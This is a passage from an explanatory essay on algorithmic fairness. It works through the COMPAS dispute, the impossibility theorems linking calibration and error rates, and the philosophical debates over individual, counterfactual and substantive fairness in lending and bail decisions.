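Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias on the basis of predictive parity. Flagged defendants were rearrested at similar rates in both groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica pointed to calibration, which also held approximately. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) reported that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

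Both sides had calculated correctly from the same data. ProPublica divided by the number of people who did or did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided by the number of people flagged. ProPublica had itself published the 63% and 59% figures. The disparity didn't depend on one particular cutoff either. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

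Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring the difference in base rates, and ProPublica replied that it had accounted for it. In its statistical model, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with similar prior records, age and sex and the same later outcome. But defendants with the same later outcome can still have differed in risk. A group with a higher base rate will usually include more people who had a high risk of rearrest but happened not to be rearrested. By citing this model, ProPublica therefore offered a more refined comparison of error rates but didn't answer Northpointe's objection.

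ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but it does not settle the dispute in either side's favor. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This raised the overall recidivism rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But the share of flagged people who reoffended depends on how many recidivists the data contain, so the figures of 63% and 59% are probably too high.

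COMPAS was less well calibrated by sex than by race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who treated women and men with a score of seven alike would hold women to a stricter standard.

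### Why the measures conflict

The COMPAS result follows from the arithmetic of the confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of true positives is Np(1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate, and the number of false positives is N(1 − p)FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive predictions that are correct. There are then (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, so

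N(1 − p)FPR = Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives the identity in Chouldechova (2017):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so that group must also have the higher false positive rate.

In the Broward data, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. A tool with COMPAS's overall PPV of 61% and overall false negative rate of 37% in both groups would still have had false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were further apart, at 45% and 23%, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

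In the loan example, p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B. With a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in each group, the identity gives false positive rates of 20% and 8.6%, as in the original table. The lender can change these numbers, but each change moves something else:

- To satisfy equalized odds, it could raise B's false positive rate to 20% and keep B's false negative rate at 20%. It would then approve 140 of B's 700 would-be defaulters along with the same 240 creditworthy applicants. Only 240 of the 380 approved applicants, or 63%, would repay, compared with 80% in A.
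- To equalise false positive rates while keeping predictive parity, it could lower A's rate to 8.6%. At a PPV of 80%, it could then approve only 171 of A's 500 creditworthy applicants, so A's false negative rate would rise from 20% to 66%.
- To satisfy demographic parity, it could approve 500 people in B. Only 300 people in B would repay, so at most 60% of those approved could do so, even if the lender found every one of them. It could instead cut approvals in A to 300, but it would then refuse at least 200 of A's 500 creditworthy applicants.

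Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group with base rate p has an approval rate of p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their approval rates are equal only when 1 − FNR = FPR. The lender then approves creditworthy people and defaulters at the same rate, so its decisions distinguish between them no better than chance.

Chouldechova's theorem covers yes-or-no predictions. If two groups have different base rates and a tool satisfies predictive parity at some threshold, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups at that threshold. The 2016 version requires the base rates and the positive predictive value (PPV) to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it excludes tools with a PPV of 100%. A lender so cautious that none of its borrowers defaults has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate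 of zero in every group. It can also have equal false negative rates, whatever the base rates, if it refuses the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a theorem about scores, which needs no threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
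- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

If a score satisfies all three, then either the inputs predict every person's outcome perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who lack it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, because at every score the share of people with the outcome matches the score. Therefore py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

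x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. With the base rates from the loan example and y = 80%, the average score of would-be defaulters would have to be 20% in group A and 8.6% in group B.

The exception for equal base rates guarantees only that some score satisfies all three conditions. A lender can meet them by giving everyone the same score, but an informative score may still violate them.

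ProPublica reported these results as showing that the bias it had found arises "inevitably from the test's design". That is true of a calibrated test, but *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of the theorem's authors, emphasises that Northpointe could have given priority to error rates instead of calibration. The survey also points out that the theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a judge who estimates risk would not avoid the conflict.

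### What approximate versions allow

Few people would call a lender unfair because its error rates differ by half a percentage point between groups, so it matters how much the conflict eases when the measures need only be nearly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. As the permitted gaps shrink to zero, one of these two exceptions must hold exactly.

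Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They show that a slight relaxation makes a large set of models available that satisfy seemingly incompatible measures, and they argue that fairness on several measures at once is much more achievable than researchers had believed. The two results are compatible, because "close" can cover a good deal in practice. The identity shows how much:

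| Base rates of A and B | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 80% and 78% | 20% and 18% | 20% and 18.9% |
| 50% and 30% | 95% and 95% | 5% and 5% | 5% and 2.1% |
| 50% and 30% | 80% and 75% | 20% and 15% | 20% and 12.1% |

A lender of ordinary accuracy can keep every gap within 2 points when base rates differ by 5 points, and a very accurate lender can keep every gap within 3 points even when base rates differ by 20. The lender in the loan example has neither similar base rates nor very high accuracy. In the last row, it accepts gaps of 5 points in PPV and in the false negative rate, but the false positive rates still differ by 8 points. Whether relaxing the criteria helps therefore depends on the data, and someone has to decide how large a gap is tolerable.

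Another approach still requires strict equality, but on fewer measures. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examined seven common measures for yes-or-no predictions, including demographic parity, predictive parity and the two halves of equalized odds. They found 12 combinations to which none of the remaining measures can be added. Seven of these contain two measures and five contain three. They count a combination as possible if the entries in the confusion matrix can vary over some range, for some range of base rates, even if the predictions are inaccurate. In the loan example, predictive parity and equal false positive rates can both hold, but only if the lender turns away two-thirds of A's creditworthy applicants.

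Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, measured how far a model departs from calibration within groups and how far it departs from equalized odds. When the inputs reveal a person's group, the best achievable combinations of the two form a convex curve, along which a model can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other. Because the curve is convex, a calibrated model can move relatively far toward equalized odds with a small loss of calibration, but further improvements of the same size require larger losses. The same pattern holds for a model that starts at equalized odds and moves toward calibration. When the inputs do not fully reveal the group, full calibration may be impossible, as it was for the recent immigrants with short credit histories in the earlier example.

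Some proposals divide the work between a model and a person. The survey describes a scheme in which the model gives calibrated scores and a person applies a threshold, and the resulting decisions have equal error rates across groups. These decisions will generally violate predictive parity, so the scheme is consistent with Chouldechova's theorem. It requires the person to apply the threshold mechanically, which reviewers may not do.

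In other schemes, the model passes some cases to a person and satisfies all the measures on the rest. Suppose the lender's model refers 500 applicants from group B to a loan officer, and only 50 of them would repay. Of the 500 who remain in the group, 250 would repay, so the base rate is 50% in both groups and the theorems no longer rule out equality on all the measures. But the theorems still apply to the combined decisions of the model and the officer. If the officer refuses all 500 referred applicants, the 50 who would have repaid are false negatives, just as if the model had refused them.

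### Error rates and the distribution of risk

Even equal base rates do not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose two groups, C and D, each contain 1,000 loan applicants, half of whom would repay. The lender has good information about C and can separate 500 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying from 500 with a 10% chance. It has poor information about D and can only separate 500 applicants with a 60% chance from 500 with a 40% chance. The lender approves everyone with a chance above 50%.

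| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 500 |
| Approved, repay | 450 | 300 |
| Approved, default | 50 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 90% | 60% |

Applicants in D face four times the error rates, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold and approval rate are the same. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To find out whether a lender holds two groups to different standards, they look at applicants at the margin, whom the lender only just approves or refuses. Each error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it depends on how risk is distributed across the whole group.

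The problem arose in research on human discrimination, where researchers cannot observe a judge's risk threshold. A high false positive rate for one group may mean that the judge detains its members at a lower level of risk, or only that more of them are high-risk. An auditor can inspect an algorithm's threshold directly.

A model can have a higher false positive rate for one group without having worse information about that group, although in the example the two occur together. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward data and compared its accuracy for Black and white defendants using AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen reoffender as riskier than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although its false positive rate was much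 higher for Black defendants.

They then deliberately made the model worse for Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them the same average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57. The Black defendants whom this model would detain are no longer the riskiest ones, and the paper calls them "unlucky".

A group's false positive rate can fall while the group is harmed. Suppose a group has 500 defendants who would not reoffend, and judges detain 100 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. The police then arrest 500 more people from the group for minor drug offences, none of whom would reoffend. If judges release all 500 of them, the rate drops to 10%, even though the original 100 are still detained and 500 more people have been arrested.

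These examples show that unequal error rates are poor evidence of a discriminatory threshold, but unequal errors can still harm people. Creditworthy applicants in D miss out on loans they would have got if the lender had known as much about them as about applicants in C, and it may be reasonable to ask the lender to collect better data.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues argue that a court should estimate each defendant's risk as accurately as it can and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and suppose that detaining a person is worthwhile only if it prevents more than c violent crimes on average. Detaining the defendant prevents p crimes on average, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than c. If a society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime,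 c is 0.25. The threshold is the same for everyone because the calculation does not use the defendant's group.

They proved that a single threshold gives the greatest total benefit, and that the best way to achieve demographic parity or equal false positive rates is to use a different threshold for each group. In general, a court that does so detains some people in one group while releasing riskier people in another. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated the thresholds for Broward County. If 25% is the best single threshold, equal false positive rates require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its discussion, in which white defendants face the stricter threshold, makes sense only in this order.)

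The 2017 paper used data on 3,377 Broward defendants to estimate the loss from such constraints, compared with a single threshold that detains the same number of people. It assumed that the court detains 30% of the defendants.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
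| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. In response to this disparity, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that much of the benefit of detention also goes to the defendant's own community, because most victims of violent crime know the offender. If so, a more lenient threshold for Black defendants would expose Black residents to more crime, and a single threshold could be best for each community considered separately.

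The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which are open to challenge in bail decisions. One is that the risk estimates are accurate, but a model trained on arrests estimates the risk of arrest rather than the risk of committing a crime. Suppose a Black defendant with an estimated risk of 25% has a true risk of 20% because of heavier policing, while the estimates for white defendants are accurate. A uniform threshold of 25% then detains Black defendants at a true risk of 20% and white defendants at 25%, which is the double standard the rule was supposed to prevent. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge the problem and recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor offences. That probably reduces the error, but nobody can measure the remaining error from arrest records alone.

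A single threshold also depends on detention being equally harmful whoever is detained. If it did more damage to Black defendants or their families, so that c was 30% for them and 25% for others, the same calculation would give two thresholds. The calculation includes only immediate effects. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a lender might reasonably set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

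A single threshold offers little protection if the person who builds the score can choose what information to leave out. The 2017 paper describes a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official sets a uniform threshold of 30%. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into those with a 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated within groups and everyone faces the same threshold, yet he detains only Black defendants. A bank could do something similar by scoring applicants on their neighbourhood alone, which would hide the creditworthy people in poor areas. An auditor therefore has to check the model's calibration, its threshold and which available information it ignores.

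Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves call a single threshold a starting point. In the expanded 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue for choosing a decision rule by its consequences, and say their criticism of strict parity applies in spirit to approximate parity too. Their main example is a college that values both academic preparation and a diverse student body. They prove that several popular fairness criteria would typically leave the college with less of both than weighing the two aims directly would. But to weigh them, the college must say how much of one it would give up for the other, and people who disagree about fairness are likely to disagree about that too.

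## Other definitions of fairness and the dispute over which one counts

Group measures compare averages, so a lender can satisfy them while treating individuals badly. A lender could equalise approval rates by approving the applicants in group B who are least likely to repay, then cite their defaults as a reason to stop lending to the group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe this trick and a milder version, in which firms interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take little care to invite the best ones. Computer scientists have therefore proposed definitions of fairness for individuals and subgroups. Philosophers have asked whether fairness requires any of these equalities.

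### Similar people, similar treatment

Individual fairness, the definition of Dwork and colleagues, requires a decision-maker to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. It needs a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants x and y, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The lender gives each applicant a probability of approval and then draws the decision at random. For yes-or-no decisions, the rule is

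|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of applicants.

Suppose the distance is the difference in the applicants' chances of repaying. Applicants with chances of 84% and 87% may then have probabilities of approval that differ by at most 3 points. The lender with a threshold of 86% refuses the first and approves the second, so their probabilities differ by 100 points. If a lender always approves applicants who are sure to repay and never approves those who are sure to default, this distance requires it to approve every other applicant with a probability equal to their chance of repaying. Half of the applicants with a 50% chance would get a loan, although each such loan loses $250 on average at the earlier rates of profit and loss.

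A more finely graded distance costs the lender less. If the distance between two applicants is ten times the difference in their chances of repaying, up to a maximum of 1, the lender can raise the probability of approval steadily from 0% for applicants with an 81% chance to 100% for those with a 91% chance. The two applicants then get loans 30% and 60% of the time.

Once the distance is fixed, Dwork and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the most profitable rule that respects it. They admit that finding and justifying the distance is much harder. They imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Comparing raw attributes is not enough. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who look different on paper but may have a similar risk of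 stroke. Conversely, the recent immigrants in the earlier example had the same short credit histories as other applicants but repaid far more often, so a distance that ignored immigration would have treated them as similar to much riskier applicants.

People who disagree about fairness can also disagree about the distance, and the formula works equally well with whichever distance they choose. Some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups, which in effect moves the strongest of these students closer to the strongest students in other groups. A supporter would say the adjusted distance reflects the students' real potential, while an opponent would say it distorts the comparison.

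Individual fairness also doesn't guarantee much to groups. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, 1,000 of 10,000 people belong to a minority. The distance divides the population into people with low and high credit scores, and the low-score cluster contains 900 members of the minority and 900 of the other 9,000 people. The rule requires similar treatment within each cluster but allows very different treatment between them. A lender hostile to the minority could show everyone in the low-score cluster an insulting advert, which would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else. If the lender also had to show its best offer equally often to the minority and everyone else, it would have to treat nearly everybody alike, whatever their credit score.

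### The same person with a different race or sex

Another definition compares each person with an imagined version of themselves. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. If X stands for the person's other recorded features and D(g′) for the decision that the person would have received in group g′, the condition is

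P(D(g) = 1 | X = x, G = g) = P(D(g′) = 1 | X = x, G = g).

To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how group membership and unobserved background factors produce the other variables. The analyst infers the background factors from the person's record, changes the person's group membership, and recalculates the features and the decision.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of group B also like red cars more than members of group A do, but are no more aggressive. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals her aggressiveness, plus 2 points if she is in group B, and the insurer charges $100 for each point of liking. A driver in B with a liking of 5 has an aggressiveness of 3. She pays $500, but if she were in group A, her liking would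 be 3 and she would pay $300. The insurer therefore fails the test even though it doesn't use anyone's group. It would pass if it subtracted 2 points for drivers in B, but it can do that only if it knows who they are.

A decision always passes the counterfactual test if it depends only on things that the protected characteristic does not cause. Suppose that prejudiced employers keep some qualified people out of work, and that these people default on loans as a result. A lender that predicted every default perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity but fail the counterfactual test, because some of the defaulters would have repaid if they had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues accept this conclusion and would have the lender predict something that race does not affect instead of default. They argue that the conflict between error rates and predictive parity then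 becomes irrelevant. But the borrower still has to repay in the actual world, and if she defaults because an employer turned her away, her credit score falls as it would after any other default.

The causal model is a strong assumption, as Kusner and colleagues say, since nobody can observe what a particular man would have been like as a woman. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) takes a 27-year-old white man with an income of 65,000 and a 60% chance of getting a loan, and asks whether he would have had the same chance as a woman. If the imagined woman keeps his income, the test detects only the direct use of sex. But sex affects the other features, and if her income can differ from his, someone must decide how much she would have earned. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that anyone who applies the test must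 first choose which imagined worlds count as close to our own.

### Scores that hold in many overlapping groups

Multicalibration extends calibration within groups to many more groups. If a lender gives all 1,000 applicants in group B a score of 30%, the score is calibrated, because 300 of them would repay, but it is no help to those 300. To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require scores to be accurate in every sufficiently large group that a simple calculation can pick out, for example by combining four facts about a person. The groups may overlap and need not involve any protected characteristic. For nearly all the members of each such group g, and for every score s, the requirement is

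|P(Y = 1 | S = s, g) − s| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance.

Suppose that 200 of the applicants in B have paid their rent on time for years, and that 180 of them would repay a loan. Their true repayment rate is 90%, so their score of 30% is 60 points too low. The learning algorithm searches for errors like this, moves the affected scores towards the observed rate, and repeats. Here it would give the 200 reliable tenants a score of 90%, which clears the 86% threshold, and the other 800 applicants a score of 15%, since 120 of them would repay. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, so the process has to end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it can start from any model without making that model less accurate.

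They strengthen calibration instead of equalising error rates because they think error rates can differ without any unfairness. In their example, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her sunny days got much gloomier forecasts than the sunny days in B. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so the forecaster could not have done better.

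Multicalibration can need much more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many cases for ordinary calibration but eight times as many for multicalibration when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. With a fixed list of groups, four times as many cases are enough for both. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) adds that measuring how far an existing model is from being multicalibrated can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one, which is a problem for outside auditors.

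Better calibration also doesn't correct a bad label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aimed to remove only the bias that a model adds to what is already in its data. If the hospital software described earlier had been multicalibrated for cost, it would have predicted spending accurately in every subgroup but still underestimated how ill Black patients were.

### Is calibration the only requirement?

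In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) examines eleven statistical criteria, including the main group measures, and argues that fairness requires none of them except perhaps calibration within groups. He uses "unfairness" to mean unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to.

His argument is a thought experiment. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the label is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 75% and 8 have coins labelled 12.5%. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 60% and 10 have coins labelled 40%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

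| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31% | 48% |

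The algorithm violates all ten criteria other than calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it ignores the rooms, and no method could predict the coins better. If the algorithm is fair, none of the ten criteria can be necessary for fairness.

The rooms resemble groups C and D in the earlier loan example, where the lender made more mistakes about the group it knew less about. Hedden accepts that such differences may be evidence of unfairness, but denies that they are unfair in themselves. He defends calibration because without it the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. He also doubts that calibration is enough, since fairness may forbid a model to use protected characteristics or proxies for them. Calibration can conflict with such a ban. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A had a 10% coin and everyone in room B had a 30% coin, a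 calibrated score would have to use the room. In that case he would be inclined to give up the ban on using group membership.

Hedden acknowledges the obvious objection that race is a basis of historical oppression and influences how people behave, whereas the rooms in his example have no effect on the coins. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) argues, in reply to Hedden, that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. For example, the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas an applicant's score is a generalisation from what other people did. Hedden can answer that a single fair case is enough for his purpose. Such a case counts against the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it does not refute the narrower claim that error rates matter between groups with a history like that of Black and white Americans.

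Others doubt that even calibration is necessary for fairness. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and argues that we should judge algorithms the same way.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes Hedden's reason for valuing calibration. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists often say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. But everyone belongs to many groups at once. In Hu's example, everyone in eight equally large groups has a score of 8 out of 10, and the table shows the share of each group with the predicted outcome.

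| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman of 20. Her score implies a chance of 80% if we think of her as white, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we consider all three facts. Statisticians call this dependence on the choice of group the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because we can always form a group from people an imperfect predictor was wrong about. Multicalibration reduces the problem but does not remove it. Hu argues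 that if we did know the right group for each person, we could read off the person's probability directly and would no longer need the reassurance of calibration.

A defender of calibration could make a weaker claim about groups, that the score is not systematically too high or too low for Black people or for white people. This seems a reasonable requirement for a risk score, and Hu's table gives no reason to reject it. But it gives Emily a much weaker assurance than the claim that her score means the same as everyone else's. Somebody must also decide which groups count, and the tool in the table would meet this standard for race but not for sex.

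### Unequal errors and their costs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rival views. Hedden asks whether a score is equally good evidence in every group, while Eva asks whether scores are accurate for each group. Eva's test, base-rate tracking, requires differences in average scores between groups to reflect differences in their base rates. He argues that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier. Any calibrated score passes, because its average in each group equals the base rate. But a lender could also pass by randomly shuffling calibrated scores among the members of each group, which would preserve the averages but make the individual scores useless. So base-rate tracking cannot be all that fairness requires. The encyclopedia also questions Eva's intuition, because airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk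 than others, and many people consider that the fair approach.

Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. A court makes a moral judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is when it decides how many innocent people to detain for each dangerous person released, and it should make the same judgement for every group. In the Broward data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants. The higher ratio for Black defendants might suggest that someone cared less about detaining them by mistake. But Hellman treats an unequal ratio only as a sign of possible unfairness, because the ratio also depends on the base rate and ProPublica's calculation applied the same cutoff to everyone.

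The same mistake can also harm one group more than another. Bail set higher than necessary may inconvenience a wealthy defendant but keep a poor one in jail for weeks. Long argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risks and harms of error, and that thresholds should differ between groups when those harms differ. The case for a single threshold uses the same reasoning but assumes that detention harms everyone equally. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, since researchers can try to measure what detention does to different people. If the difference in harm comes from poverty, a threshold that depends on a defendant's means would fit the argument better than one that depends on race.

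Lazar and Stone make the most direct case for judging a model by how well it works for a disadvantaged group. On their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for that group than for advantaged ones and its users could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the others. They argue that using such a model reinforces existing injustice, especially when past injustice is the reason it works badly. For example, a lender's model would be unfair if it were less accurate for recent immigrants and the lender could cheaply improve it by obtaining their rent records. Hedden's algorithm makes twice as many mistakes in room B as in room A, but it is not unfair by this test, because the people in room B are not a disadvantaged group and nobody can predict the coins better.

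This makes the view hard to refute with an example about coins. Lazar and Stone say that we have reasons to care about unequal performance in a society with a particular history, and deny that these reasons must apply in every imaginable world. But it is hard to decide what counts as unreasonable. If improving predictions for 1,000 immigrants would lower accuracy by half a point for 9,000 other applicants, the lender cannot work out from their principle what to do.

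### Can race be separated from everything that goes with it?

Most of these views assume that we can compare people who differ in race or sex but are otherwise alike. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt this. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from their work, an algorithm with no information about anyone's sex learns that people who studied mathematics make successful programmers. But society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If that steering is part of what it is to be a man or a woman, the algorithm is using sex when it favours people who studied mathematics.

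The same question arises when a lender refuses a Black applicant because of her low income and approves a white applicant with a higher one. On the usual view, the two applicants are not alike, so the different decisions are not evidence of unfairness. But if low income is part of what it is to be Black in America, as some philosophers hold, then adjusting for income removes part of what the analyst wanted to study. The problem is worse for counterfactual fairness, because its equations treat race as a separate variable that an analyst can change while keeping the person's background factors fixed.

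Weinberger replies that researchers can still study discrimination as a matter of cause and effect if they focus on the signals of race or sex. For example, they can send employers identical CVs under different names. This changes what the employer believes about the applicant's race, without requiring the researchers to imagine the applicant growing up as a different race. The reply works well when a decision-maker responds to a recognisable signal. It helps less with a lending model that uses only incomes, debts and postcodes, because we would first have to decide which of these signal race and which are just facts about the applicant's finances.

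In its strongest form, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies that we can learn nothing about fairness between real racial groups from measures based on a race label in the data. That seems too strong, because COMPAS falsely flagged people recorded as Black nearly twice as often as people recorded as white, and those errors affected them whichever account of race is correct. It is harder to reject the more modest conclusion that anyone who says a disparity disappears "after adjusting for income" has made a choice about what race includes and should defend it.

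### Complaints that need no comparison

Suppose a lender ignores all information about its applicants and approves 40% of them by lottery. The lottery satisfies demographic parity because approval rates are the same in every group, equalized odds because error rates are the same, individual fairness because similar people have the same chance, and counterfactual fairness because nobody's race makes a difference. A reliable borrower who loses the draw may still feel that she deserved the loan, and her complaint does not depend on how the lender treated anyone else.

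The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses several complaints of this kind. The simplest is that the system is inaccurate, either because it is a poor system in general or because a good system was wrong about one person. The general complaint is easier to justify, because every method of prediction is sometimes wrong about someone.

A decision can also be arbitrary. If the training data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who all defaulted, a model may score the next Jamila lower because of her name. Creel and Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when every lender uses the same model or the same flawed data, like the five lenders in the earlier example. Some people will disagree that a single arbitrary refusal is harmless.

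Some people object to being judged by even accurate statistics. A lender, for example, may refuse an applicant who has never defaulted because people with similar records often do. (A later section describes experiments on how strongly people dislike being reduced to numbers.) A complete ban on such generalisations would make lending impossible, and human loan officers rely on them too. Some philosophers therefore ask for more detailed information about each person. Eidelson would allow generalisations even about race or sex, as long as the decision-maker also considers how the individual has used her autonomy to live differently from the rest of the group. Schauer, by contrast, argues that equality sometimes requires us to ignore real differences between people.

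Finally, a person may complain that nobody can tell her how the system reached its decision. An explanation lets her find and correct mistakes. Vredenburgh adds that people need to know how institutions make decisions so that they can plan their lives and stand up for themselves. Others think institutions owe people an explanation as a matter of respect, even if it would change nothing. The usual reply is that human minds are opaque too, and philosophers disagree about whether to hold machines to a higher standard. That comparison matters little for finding errors. If the lender wrongly listed a paid debt as unpaid, the applicant needs to know that it counted against her, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

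### Judging the policy instead of the model

All these complaints take the decision itself for granted, which Green (2022) considers the mistake in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. He imagines a risk tool that predicts perfectly which defendants will reoffend. The tool satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, but it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail before trial, because a larger share of them would reoffend. Green attributes this difference to past and present discrimination, and says that biased arrest records account for only part of it. The tool would in effect punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them, while appearing completely fair.

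Under Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, he first asks whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he accepts the usual measures. Otherwise he looks for reforms before or after the decision. A government can reduce the differences in risk beforehand, for example through education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which he cites as reducing crime. It can also make a high score less harmful afterwards by detaining fewer people or supporting those at high risk. According to Green, several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in reoffending.

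He waits until then to ask whether an algorithm would help, and the useful algorithm may not be a risk score. For instance, several US states use software to clear old criminal records faster.

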